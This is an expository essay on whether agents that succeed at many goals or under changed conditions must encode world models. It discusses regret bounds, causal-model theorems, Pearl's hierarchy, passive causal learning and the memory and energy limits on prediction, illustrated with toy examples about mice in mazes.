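The argument depends on how much betting wrongly lowers an agent's chance of winning. If an event has a 75% chance of occurring, an agent that always bets on it wins 75% of the time, and one that always bets against it wins 25%, which is two thirds less. An agent that bets against it with probability w therefore has a regret of two thirds of w. If average regret over all bets is 2%, wrong choices on bets at least this lopsided can make up no more than 3% of all bets. When a bet is close to even, choosing wrongly barely lowers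 the chance of winning, so the agent may know very little about such bets.

Simple bets of this kind show only which side of 50% a probability lies on. A perfect agent bets the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance, and Nayebi proves that in some environments no collection of such bets can distinguish the two. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and betting on a lottery with known odds, which serve the same purpose as the ticket price in the previous section's coin example. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. This method works even for events one step ahead, so probabilities can be estimated without long sequences of sub-goals.

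### What memory has to keep apart

Wentworth's argument that a small memory stores the posterior applied only to perfect decisions. Nayebi proves a related result for agents that do well but not perfectly. Suppose two corridors look alike, and food lies ahead 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. A mouse whose memory is the same in both has to bet the same way in both, so its regret averages at least one third over the two, however it bets. If a mouse's average regret is lower than that, its memory must differ between the corridors.

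Nayebi's result allows the agent to also remember any amount of useless detail, because it does not require the smallest possible memory. Like Wentworth's result, it covers only differences that matter for some choice the agent must make.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that moves between environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions at the same place, good policies usually pass through that place, and a wrong action there substantially reduces performance. Then if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both environments, its memory on reaching that place must tend to differ between them.

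They tested this in a small simulated world where a corridor led to a fork. The agent could see whether its goal was the end of the upper or the lower arm. In half the episodes, the controls for "up" and "down" were swapped without warning. An agent that picked an arm at random and committed to it would have succeeded half the time. Over eight training runs, the agents with no memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because many of them hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Agents that could see their last few moves reached 88%, and two kinds of recurrent network, which carry an internal state from step to step, reached 75% and 78%. A recurrent network that was given information about the controls did no better than 78%, so its remaining failures probably came from the difficulty of training it.

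Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the hidden setting from the agents' internal activity. When an agent first arrived at the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor indicates the setting. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, accuracy was 97% to 100% for agents with memory and remained at 50% for those without.

For this task, the agent only needs to remember one bit, which is whether the controls are normal or swapped. Like the gambler who remembered only whether to back heads or tails, it can succeed without storing any probabilities in memory. To prove that local transition probabilities can be decoded from memory, Yamin and colleagues need a further assumption, that the memory is good enough to predict the value of each action for a set of test goals. Those values are averages over the possible next states,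 so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. In the experiment, a decoder reading one recurrent network's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a guess that ignored the memory.

### How much a single reward requires

All these results rely on the agent having many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an outsider learns about the environment from a policy that is optimal for a single goal. The agent's reward depends on its state, and its policy assigns one action to each state.

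With n states and m actions (n no longer stands for depth), there are mⁿ possible tables. Before seeing the policy, the outsider considers all possible transition functions equally likely. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one table is best into an equally likely environment where another is best. Each table is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, so seeing which one the agent uses narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to exactly n log₂ m bits of information.

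For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition probabilities, so the policy provides about one bit for every 41 of them. The policy table can hold at most 46 bits, and the result shows that all of them depend on the environment. It does not show what form a model inside the agent would take.

The figure is the same for rewards over a limited time, discounted future rewards and long-run averages. It even holds for an agent that looks only one step ahead, if the agent could start in any state. This agrees with the theorem about immediate goals, because the 46 bits identify which actions are better than others without limiting any single probability.

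The calculation assumes perfect policies and an outsider who starts with no reason to expect different actions to have different effects. An outsider who already knew that "forward" usually moves the agent forward would learn less from the policy.

### Models of part of the world

Few agents are competent everywhere, and an agent may know some transitions well and others not at all. A mouse, for example, could have an accurate model of the door it uses every night and know nothing about the rest of the building. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a worst-case guarantee does not distinguish an agent that misunderstands a vital bottleneck from one that fails at something irrelevant. They instead use deep goals to test transitions one at a time. For each transition that passes, they derive an error limit with one term proportional to 1/n and another proportional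 to δ.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves a similar result for "affordances", the actions that reliably do what the agent intends in a given state. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is beside the block, but not when the gripper is across the room. The paper shows that an agent that plans well using its affordances must encode a model of what those actions do, but need not encode anything about other actions.

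The theorem still holds if the agent occasionally fails badly. Suppose an agent's chance of success falls more than 0.1 below the best possible on at most 1% of tasks of depth 50. Then the chance that a recovered probability is off by more than about 0.18 is below one in 2,000. This assumes that failures are independent across tasks, which seems optimistic, because a mouse that is wrong about the door will tend to fail at every task that involves the door.

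Partial models can also reduce the computation needed for planning. In simulated block-moving tasks, Khetarpal and colleagues used a large language model to predict the effects of a robot's actions. In the three-block task, a search over every action found no reward within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first narrowed the choice to affordances, the search succeeded after 2.75 simulations on average. Each method was run only four times. The researchers also built in the partial model themselves, so the result is evidence that such models are useful, not that agents develop them.

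### From a recoverable model to one inside the agent

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The difference is easiest to see in an agent that does no planning. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. At 25 attempts for each combination, the outsider needs about 50,000 questions. An engineer who knew the environment could work out the right first action for every question and store the answers on a chip. Another 400 entries would give the next step from each state towards every other.

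The chip would succeed at all the goals in the proof, and the outsider could recover every transition probability from it to the promised accuracy. But the chip would only look up answers. The chance that the door opens would be implicit in where a row of answers changes from "right" to "left", and no part of the chip would use it as a probability.

Even so, this is a stronger sense of "model" than the one under which a doorstop counted as a good regulator, because a doorstop would fail this test. The outsider also uses the same procedure for every agent and environment the theorem covers, which leaves less room to read a model into the system than when an observer designs a special interpretation for it.

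The chip also wastes storage by holding 50,000 answers that could be computed from 2,000 probabilities. With 250 attempts, it would need to hold 500,000 answers. Cifuentes calculates that the full family of goals allowed by the theorem grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical table could cover it. An agent that handled a large part of this family would have to compute its answers from something smaller, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. But this argument depends on storage being limited, which is not a premise of the theorem.

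Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that a general agent must have the information that a model of its environment would contain. But engineers may not have to build a model in, because training without one could produce that information as a by-product.

The test can also miss a model that the agent has. An agent might know exactly how often the door opens but plan badly, so a model inferred from its choices would be wrong. Looking at its internal activity might reveal more. A transition function also doesn't show which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. To infer that, Richens and Everitt needed an agent that copes with changes to the environment itself.

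### Whether real agents face such varied goals

Harwood and colleagues consider this class of goals unnatural. A mouse, for example, has no need to get through a door at most 17 times out of 25. But the proof shows only that these goals are sufficient, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets would also work. Nayebi's lotteries have a fairly natural counterpart in an animal choosing between an uncertain source of food and one whose reliability it knows.

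Some of the other assumptions fit an animal's life less well. The mouse in the proof has unlimited time and can always return to the door, but a cat can kill a real mouse. The theorem therefore does not cover transitions into death, although natural selection presumably acts strongly on what animals know about them.

Richens and colleagues suggest that planning and imagination might have evolved because animals needed to achieve many goals without practice, when a failed attempt could be fatal, even without special pressure from social life or uncertain food supplies. This explanation assumes that animals have low failure rates over a rich set of goals, which even the agents in the paper's experiment did not achieve. Artificial agents that follow written instructions may fit this assumption better, because a user can ask them for almost any sequence of steps with almost any alternatives.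 However, their environments are neither small nor fully visible.

An agent can succeed at several goals without an accurate model of everything in its environment. Suppose an agent in the environment with 20 states and 5 actions knows the best way to reach each state. Its 20 policies contain at most 46 bits each, or about 930 bits in total. That is about half a bit for each free transition probability, whereas specifying them all to five binary digits would take about 9,500 bits. The agent would always know which way to go, but its policies could contain only rough information about how often each door sticks.

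## When the model must be causal

An agent can achieve many goals without knowing what causes what. In the mouse's maze, a timer lights a lamp and drops food into a dish at the same moment. The mouse would predict its meals just as well if it believed the lamp released the food, or the falling food switched on the lamp. These beliefs lead to different actions only when somebody interferes, for example by switching on the lamp by hand. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent copes well with enough interference of this kind, its policy must contain the causal structure of its environment.

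### Seeing, doing and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) divides questions about a system into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Questions about association ask what one observation indicates about another. Questions about intervention ask what would happen if somebody set a variable from outside. Counterfactual questions ask how a case with a known outcome would have turned out if something had been different.

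They illustrate the levels with an invented disease. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to it. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure and none of the others do. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest.

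| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of patients survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who went without it and died, what share would have survived with it? | 2% |

Patients on the drug do better because doctors mostly give it to people with resistance. An official who mistook this association for the drug's effect and made everyone take it would cut overall survival from 44% to 25%. The counterfactual answer is low because almost everyone who died without the drug lacked resistance, and the drug would have killed them too.

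### Why observation does not settle what an experiment would show

Suppose two fair coin flips determine each patient's treatment and outcome. If the treatment is useless, the first flip might determine who gets it and the second who recovers. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated.

An effective treatment can produce the same records as a useless one. Suppose each patient flips two coins and gets the treatment only when the coins match. Patients whose first coin lands heads recover with or without it. The treatment would also save patients who flip tails and then heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients therefore recover. Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%.

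A randomised trial would reveal this effect, but trials can miss other effects. Suppose treated patients recover when the second coin lands heads, and untreated patients recover when it lands tails. A trial would find a recovery rate of 50% in both groups, just as it would for a useless treatment. But a patient who took this treatment and died would have lived without it, whereas a patient who died after taking a useless treatment would have died anyway.

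The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that such ambiguity is the normal case. If a system is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over possible systems, the probability is zero that its associations determine the answer to every question about interventions, or that its interventions determine the answer to every counterfactual question. There are exceptions, such as a lamp that always copies its switch, for which experiments do determine what would have happened in each case. The theorem also applies only to data without further assumptions, and someone who already knows part of the causal graph can often calculate an intervention's effect from observations alone.

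A successful agent may not need a causal model, because making good decisions might require answers to only a few causal questions. Richens and Everitt make this point, but they also prove that a causal model is necessary for one class of decisions.

### Decisions under changed conditions

In their set-up, an environment consists of a finite number of variables joined in a causal graph. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and some of the variables. For example, a doctor might decide whether to give a painkiller without knowing which of two diseases the patient has.

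The environment then changes through what Richens and Everitt call local interventions. A local intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule that depends only on that variable's value. It might force the lamp on, reverse it so that it is off whenever it would have been on, or move an object one metre to the left. A rule such as "make the lamp follow the food" does not qualify, because it would create a causal loop if the food already depended on the lamp. Local interventions are well defined whatever the causal graph is, so the proof does not assume the structure it is meant to recover.

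A mixture of interventions applies one of several interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. The agent knows these probabilities and picks a policy accordingly. Regret here is the difference in expected utility between the best policy and the agent's, not a proportion as in the theorem about many goals.

If the agent chooses perfectly under every mixture of local interventions, an outsider can use its decisions to recover the causal graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the utility. This includes variables that matter only because the agent sees them. The outsider needs to know the utility function and the list of variables, but does not need to observe the variables' values.

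The theorem has a few further conditions. The list of variables must include every common cause. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could ignore its surroundings. The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced ones. For example, a variable might affect only the spread of another variable's values and leave the average utility of every decision unchanged, in which case the agent's choices would not reveal the effect.

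### How a switching point reveals a cause

Suppose the mouse scores one point if it visits the dish when there is food or stays in its nest when there is none. As before, when somebody forces the lamp on, food comes in only one minute out of ten, so a perfect mouse stays in the nest.

This choice shows only that food is less likely than not. To find the probability itself, the outsider mixes two interventions. With probability q, somebody forces the lamp on and does nothing else. Otherwise, somebody puts food in the dish by hand. The mouse knows q but cannot see the lamp or the dish, so it does not know which has happened.

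The dish is now empty with probability 0.9q. A perfect mouse stays in the nest when this is more than one half, which means when q is more than 5/9. The outsider varies q, sees the mouse switch at 5/9, and works backwards:

P(no food | do(lamp = on)) = 0.5 / (5/9) = 0.9.

The hand-placed food provides a standard of comparison, just as the lotteries with known odds do in Nayebi's version of the theorem about many goals.

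The outsider then repeats the procedure with the lamp forced off and gets 0.9 again, so the lamp does not cause the food. If somebody forces the timer instead, food always comes when the timer is on and never when it is off, so the timer is a cause. A mouse that believed the lamp released the food would visit the dish at every value of q, so the outsider would see its mistake.

In larger environments, the outsider has to distinguish direct causes from remote ones. To do this, the outsider fixes all the other variables, changes one, and sees whether the probability of the effect changes. The outsider starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back along the arrows to their causes.

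### Imperfect agents and 1,000 simulated environments

Suppose the mouse's regret can be as high as 0.1 points. It may choose wrongly whenever its two options differ by no more than that, so it could switch at any q between 0.50 and 0.61. The outsider's estimate of the chance of food after somebody forces the lamp on could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.18, although the true figure is 0.10. Halving the maximum regret narrows the range to between 0.05 and 0.14.

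The possible error has roughly halved too. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, when regret is small, the worst error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove a converse, that an agent with a slightly inaccurate causal model can use it to choose policies whose regret is at most proportional to the model's error.

Weak causes become undetectable first. If the lamp's warmth raised the chance of food from 10% to 12%, the outsider couldn't reliably detect this from either mouse's choices. The outsider includes an arrow only when the difference is too large for the agent's mistakes to explain, so the recovered graph may lack arrows for weak causes but contains no false arrows.

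Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two possible decisions and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The method correctly identified the cause about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when the limit on regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions. The average error seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret.

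The agents in this simulation were not trained. Richens and Everitt calculated the best decision from the true model and had the agent choose at random whenever both decisions were within the regret limit. The simulation therefore supports the claim that fairly poor decisions can reveal causal structure, but it is not evidence that training produces agents with low regret under so many changes.

### What the agent knows about the change

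The theorem assumes the agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients. To make good decisions straight away, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

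This assumption strengthens the result because it makes the agent's task easier. An agent that does well without the information would do at least as well if it received the information and ignored it, so it must have the same causal knowledge. However, low regret may be impossible for an agent that cannot detect the change. A mouse that sees only a lit lamp cannot tell whether the timer or a cleaner switched it on, so causal knowledge alone would not prevent a wasted trip.

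An agent in this position could work out what has probably changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that assigns probabilities to the state of its environment and to the possible changes, and updates them together. The paper proves that this preserves the mathematical structure that standard methods for planning in partly hidden environments rely on. The planner starts with a causal model, so the paper shows how an agent could use one but not how it would acquire one.

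The number of changes is a more serious restriction. The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, and no animal or machine has faced close to that range. Richens and Everitt expect that agents coping with fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph. For example, a mouse that had dealt with cleaners and broken bulbs might know that the lamp does not produce food without knowing about the timer.

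### When decisions affect the environment

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect any variable that affects its utility. This assumption fits a doctor making a diagnosis or a program sorting photographs, but not a mouse that opens a door to reach food, or most other behaviour we would call control.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the result holds without this assumption. A workshop paper from the same year, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives a method for recovering the model. In one example, an AI system controls a sprinkler, gaining points for wet grass and losing points for using water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. If the outsider already knows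 how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, they can work out how likely rain is in each month from the system's responses to changed conditions.

The method still relies on switching points, but it requires the agent to decide perfectly and the outsider to know the direct effects of the agent's decision in advance. The number of calculations can also grow exponentially with the number of variables.

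The method also works in environments with several agents. The outsider can recover the whole causal model from one agent's perfect responses, then calculate the best policy for every other agent in the same environment. In tasks with many time steps, the method recovers causal links between variables both within a time step and from one step to the next.

### New goals and new conditions

The transition function recovered in the theorem about many goals already has some causal content. Nayebi proves that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered probabilities describe what would happen if the agent took that action. If choosing an action only approximates an intervention, the mismatch adds to the error.

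But a state usually contains several variables, and Nayebi notes that the transition function does not generally determine which of them causes which. Suppose the mouse waits for a minute. With probability 0.1, the next state has the lamp on and food in the dish, and with probability 0.9, it has the lamp off and the dish empty. These probabilities are the same whether the timer controls both, the lamp releases the food, or the food switches on the lamp. As long as nobody interferes, each goal has the same best policies in all three cases, so we could not infer the direction of cause even from perfect success at every goal.

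If the mouse had a pedal that controlled the lamp, the three cases would differ, because the transition function would include the effect of pressing the pedal. The causal knowledge an agent needs for its goals therefore depends on what its actions can change. If an agent cannot influence simultaneous variables separately, it needs to know which causes which only when changes come from outside.

In the setting that Richens and Everitt study, competence under new conditions is also more demanding than competence at new goals. An outsider who knows an agent's best decisions for one utility function under all local changes can work out the best decisions for any other utility function over the same variables, but the reverse does not hold in general.

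Neither kind of competence guarantees knowledge of counterfactuals. Suppose the mouse can push a left or a right door, and each opens half the time. A single latch might release both doors together, or it might always release one and block the other. The transition function is the same in both cases. But if the mouse has just pushed the left door and it stayed shut, the right door would also have stayed shut with the first kind of latch and would have opened with the second.

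Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of the transition function does not generally settle such questions unless the outcome of every action is certain. To answer them, an agent would also need to know how chance jointly affects the outcomes of different actions. A mouse that can push only one door at a time, and finds the latch reset before every push, would get no more food by knowing this about the doors, so selection for success at such tasks would not favour a mouse that knew it.

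### Why a causal model can be shorter

The argument so far has been that causal models lead to better decisions. They can also take less storage. Dominik Janzing, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues developed the idea that causal systems consist of independent mechanisms. The process that produces a cause and the process by which that cause produces its effect can usually change separately.

Suppose rain sometimes floods a corridor. A model in the causal direction needs three numbers: the probability of rain, the probability of a flood when it rains, and the probability of a flood when it does not. A model in the reverse direction also needs three: the probability of a flood, the probability of rain when there is a flood, and the probability of rain when there is not. In a single place, the two models are equally long and make the same predictions.

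Now suppose the mouse's descendants spread to a second place where rain is more common, but the corridors drain in the same way.

| Probability | Dry place | Rainy place |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal direction* | | |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Flood, given rain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flood, given no rain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Reverse direction* | | |
| Flood | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Rain, given a flood | 0.67 | 0.92 |
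| Rain, given no flood | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Only one number changes in the causal model, while all three change in the reverse model. Across ten places that differ only in how often it rains, the causal model needs 12 numbers, ten for the probability of rain and two for flooding. The reverse model needs 30.

The saving depends on what varies between places. If it rained equally often everywhere but the corridors drained differently, the causal model would need 21 numbers. If both rain and drainage varied, it would need 30, the same as the reverse model. A learner that has only lived in one place saves nothing by getting the causal direction right. Limited memory therefore favours causal models for much the same reason that competence does, because conditions change one mechanism at a time.

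A causal model should also be faster to correct, since the learner has to update only the mechanisms that have changed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared two models of a single cause and effect, one in the causal direction and one in the reverse direction. When an intervention changed the distribution of the cause, the causal model adapted much faster.

Mechanisms are not always independent. Richens and Everitt note that assuming independence means assuming that no agents helped produce the data. A cat that hunts wherever the mice feed will move when the food moves, so one change causes another.

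Experiments with trained models suggest that a causal graph helps only in some circumstances. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with the correct graph and models without one, using matched training data. The graph had no direct benefit when the models could observe everything, even under conditions outside the training data. It helped when the layout changed and when part of the environment was hidden, where it limited the spread of errors.

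### Can a passive learner acquire causal knowledge?

Many AI systems learn mainly from data others have collected. A language model, for example, spends most of its training predicting the next word of existing text. The causal hierarchy theorem seems to imply that such a system can learn only associations.

Richens and Everitt's theorem strengthens this objection. If coping with change requires causal knowledge, and the training data do not determine the causal structure, no training method can guarantee that an agent will cope. Richens and Everitt consider a program that learns to predict a label from some features, such as a disease from its symptoms. Even unlimited records from one unchanging environment would generally not show whether the label causes the features or the reverse, so training on them could not guarantee that the program would adapt to changes in either. Further assumptions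 or unlabelled data from the changed environment might settle the direction of causation.

One reply is that a passive learner's data can still include the results of interventions. Text contains reports of medical trials, repairs and failed recipes, which describe what happened after somebody intervened. Critics such as Moritz Willig and colleagues have objected that language models merely recite causal facts from their training text, and so should not be expected to generalise to new causal systems.

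*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a passive learner could discover causal links that its training data did not contain. Each episode used a simulated system of five variables with a new random causal graph. The agent could first set each variable once and watch what happened. It then had to make a given variable as large as possible.

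The researchers trained a neural network only to imitate recordings of an expert, which first experimented and then used the results. In the training recordings, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the test, E depended mainly on D or on a chain of causes that ran through D. The network still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the best possible choices significantly more closely than they matched those of four simpler rules, including ones based on correlations and one that repeated whichever action had produced the highest value so far.

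The network could not have learned from the recordings that D affected E, so it must have learned this from its own experiments. It had learned passively how to experiment and how to use the results. Follow-up tests confirmed that it could not succeed without intervening during the test.

A harder version had ten variables and a cue that marked five of them as relevant. The network learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, even for combinations that had never appeared in training.

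These results do not conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contained interventions and their effects, even though the learner was passive. The recordings were also unusually good for this purpose, since an expert produced them and there were enough that the network never saw the same episode twice.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. When its prompt included a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the same kind of strategy to new cases. This result refutes the claim that predicting text can never produce a usable causal strategy, but it does not show how often a language model would use one without such examples. Developers often train language models further by having them act and receive feedback, so the objection about passive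 data applies only partly to the finished systems.

In the five-variable task, the network received each variable as a separate number. An animal or a robot has to find the variables itself from what it sees and hears. Lampinen and colleagues got passive learning to work from images with the help of verbal explanations. But *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* concludes that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensor readings is practically intractable when the learner sees few interventions.

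## What limited resources make a learner keep

The theorems about goals and interventions do not account for how much memory and computation a learner uses, so they give no reason to prefer a compact model to a chip that stores 50,000 ready-made answers. That reason has to come from limits on memory and computation, which do not all favour the same kind of model.

### Five limits that can disagree

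Suppose a mouse's food appears on the left or the right each evening, in a random-looking sequence that repeats every 1,000 evenings. One mouse follows the rule "go where the food was 1,000 evenings ago". The rule is short, but the mouse must remember the last 1,000 evenings, which takes 1,000 bits. Another mouse inherits the sequence as a list. Its rule is about 1,000 bits long, but between evenings it only has to remember its place in the list, which takes about ten bits. A shortage of working memory favours the second mouse, while a limit on how much a parent can pass on favours the first.

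Computation time is a separate limit. A short program can produce the digits of π, but looking up the thousandth digit in a printed table is much faster.

| Scarce resource | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Working memory, carried from one moment to the next | Brief summaries of the past, even if the rule that uses them is long |
| Description length, the bits needed to specify the rule | Short rules, even if they are slow or need a large working memory |
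| Computation time | Stored answers and rough approximations |
| Data | Simple rules that a few examples can support, even if they are less accurate |
| Energy | Forgetting whatever does not help with prediction |

### Description length

The description length of a body of data, under a given model, is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data once the model is known. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write this total for a set of inputs x and labels y as

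L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the length of the model p. A label to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, a label with a probability of one quarter costs two, and a label the model was nearly sure of costs almost nothing. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total.

Suppose a lamp correctly shows the mouse where the food is on 90% of evenings. A valve in the feeding pipe sends the food left or right, and its position correctly predicts the side on 99% of evenings. The rule "follow the lamp" takes 20 bits to state, and the rule for reading the valve takes 100. Without a rule, recording which side the food is on takes one bit per evening. With the lamp rule it takes 0.47 bits on average, and with the valve rule 0.08.

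| Evenings | No rule | Lamp | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 bits | 29 bits | 102 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 67 bits | 108 bits |
| 500 | 500 bits | 254 bits | 140 bits |

The lamp rule becomes worth its 20 bits after about 38 evenings, and the valve rule overtakes it after about 206. The best model therefore depends on how much data the learner has, even though the world stays the same.

Short rules that fit the data also deserve some trust because few short rules exist. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. For k = 20, that is about a million. A rule that is wrong at least 10% of the time has at most a 0.9²⁰⁰ chance of fitting 200 independent examples perfectly. Even with a million such rules, the chance that any of them fits is below one in a thousand. So if a 20-bit rule fits all 200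 examples, it is very probably right more than 90% of the time, as long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

### Could the shortest description be physics?

The shortest complete description of the mouse's world may not mention doors or corridors. If the basic laws of physics are simple and deterministic, those laws and the starting positions of all the particles fix everything that happens afterwards, so adding facts about doors would only make the description longer. A learner that chose models only for their shortness would then prefer one without everyday concepts.

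One reply is that no learner could run such a model. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) point out in *Computational Mechanics* that this length can stay small while the time and storage needed to run the program grow without bound. For example, an animal that has to choose a corridor within a second cannot simulate the air inside the corridor.

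A second reply is that the learner has to describe its own observations, and it never observes the starting positions. Suppose small errors double every second, as they may in a chaotic system. To forecast 100 seconds further ahead with the same accuracy, the learner would have to know each starting quantity to 100 more binary digits. Digits it cannot measure act as noise, and knowing the laws does not shorten the description of noise. But the rule "a shut door stays shut until something pushes it" holds whatever those digits are, so it shortens the description of what the learner observes. This reply works only if the world contains regularities that a learner can use without knowing the details, which Ruthenis also assumes.

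### Keeping only what predicts

The information bottleneck method applies a similar trade-off to memory. The learner compresses its past into a memory that should share as much information as possible with the future and as little as possible with the past. It minimises

I(past; memory) − λ × I(memory; future),

where I is mutual information and λ sets how much a bit of prediction is worth in bits of memory.

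For the learner that watched ten flips of a coin with an unknown bias, remembering the exact number of heads takes 3.5 bits and provides 0.22 bits of information about the next flip. If it remembers only whether the number was low (0 to 3), middling (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10), it needs about 1.6 bits and keeps 85% of that predictive information. If it remembers only which side came up more often, it needs one bit and keeps about 70%. When memory is scarce, the last two bits or so of the exact count may not be worth storing.

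The smallest memory that preserves all of a learner's predictive accuracy consists of what Shalizi and Crutchfield call causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen afterwards, so a learner that knows the causal state can forget the history.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no memory smaller than the causal states predicts as well. If a memory lumps together two histories that give different probability distributions over futures, the learner must predict with a blend of the two. A blend of different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies, so the predictions get worse. A memory that loses no accuracy must therefore keep different causal states apart. Dividing a causal state into several would use more memory without improving any prediction. The causal states are therefore the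 only smallest memory that loses no accuracy, except that histories with zero probability can be grouped in any way. The result resembles Wentworth's theorem about memory, with future observations in place of future decisions.

The proof covers sequences of discrete symbols whose statistics do not change over time, and it assumes the learner must predict accurately arbitrarily far ahead. A learner that plans only a week ahead can merge two histories that differ only in what they imply about next year.

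The name "causal state" can mislead, because Shalizi and Crutchfield use causality in what they call an extremely weak sense, adapted from David Hume, in which a cause is what regularly comes before its effect. If the lamp in the maze lit up a moment before the food dropped, "the lamp has just come on" would be a causal state. The mouse could use it to make correct predictions as long as nobody interfered, but not to predict what happens when a cleaner flips the switch. A learner can therefore have all the causal states of its environment without having a causal model in Richens and Everitt's sense.

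### A cat that never comes two nights running

Suppose a cat visits the maze on some nights. It never comes two nights in a row, and after a night off it comes with probability one half. Mathematicians call this the golden mean process because the number of possible records of its visits follows the Fibonacci numbers (two for one night, three for two, five for three), and the ratio between successive Fibonacci numbers approaches the golden mean.

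There are two causal states. If the cat came last night, it will stay away tonight. If it did not, tonight is a coin toss. Nothing that happened earlier makes any difference. In the long run the cat comes on a third of nights, so the mouse is in the first state a third of the time and in the second state two thirds of the time. The entropy of the state is

−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits,

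which is how much memory the best possible predictor needs.

That memory gives the mouse little information about the future. Without it, the mouse's uncertainty about tonight is also 0.92 bits, since the cat comes on a third of nights. With it, the mouse has no uncertainty a third of the time and one bit the rest of the time, which averages 0.67 bits. The memory therefore removes only 0.25 bits of uncertainty. Later nights add nothing, so the entire past and future share only 0.25 bits of information.

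To know when it is safe to go out, the mouse has to remember whether the cat came last night. That takes 0.92 bits, so the mouse cannot store only those 0.25 bits. What the cat does next only partly reveals whether it came last night, because it may stay away tonight either way. A good predictor may therefore have to store much more information than shows up in its predictions.

### The energy cost of useless memory

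Memory that does not help with prediction also wastes energy. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider a small physical system, such as a molecule in a cell, that a changing signal pushes around. Its state at time t shares some information with the current signal, which they call its memory, and some with the next value of the signal, which they call its predictive power. They prove that when the signal changes, the average energy lost is

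k_B T ln 2 × (memory − predictive power),

with both quantities in bits, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. They call the difference "useless nostalgia".

A molecular switch that recorded whether the cat came would hold 0.92 bits of memory and 0.25 bits of predictive power. The difference, 0.67 bits, sets the minimum energy the switch would lose each night. At room temperature, that minimum is about 0.012 electronvolts, or 2% of what a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP.

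This example also shows that limits on energy and on memory can favour different models. The switch stores only what the best predictor must store, but it still loses energy to nostalgia. A switch with a less reliable record would lose less energy but predict less well, and a switch with no memory would lose none. So the theorem does not show that saving energy leads to a model. Still and colleagues conclude only that if a system has to keep some memory, it should get as much predictive power from it as possible, which is also the aim of the information bottleneck.

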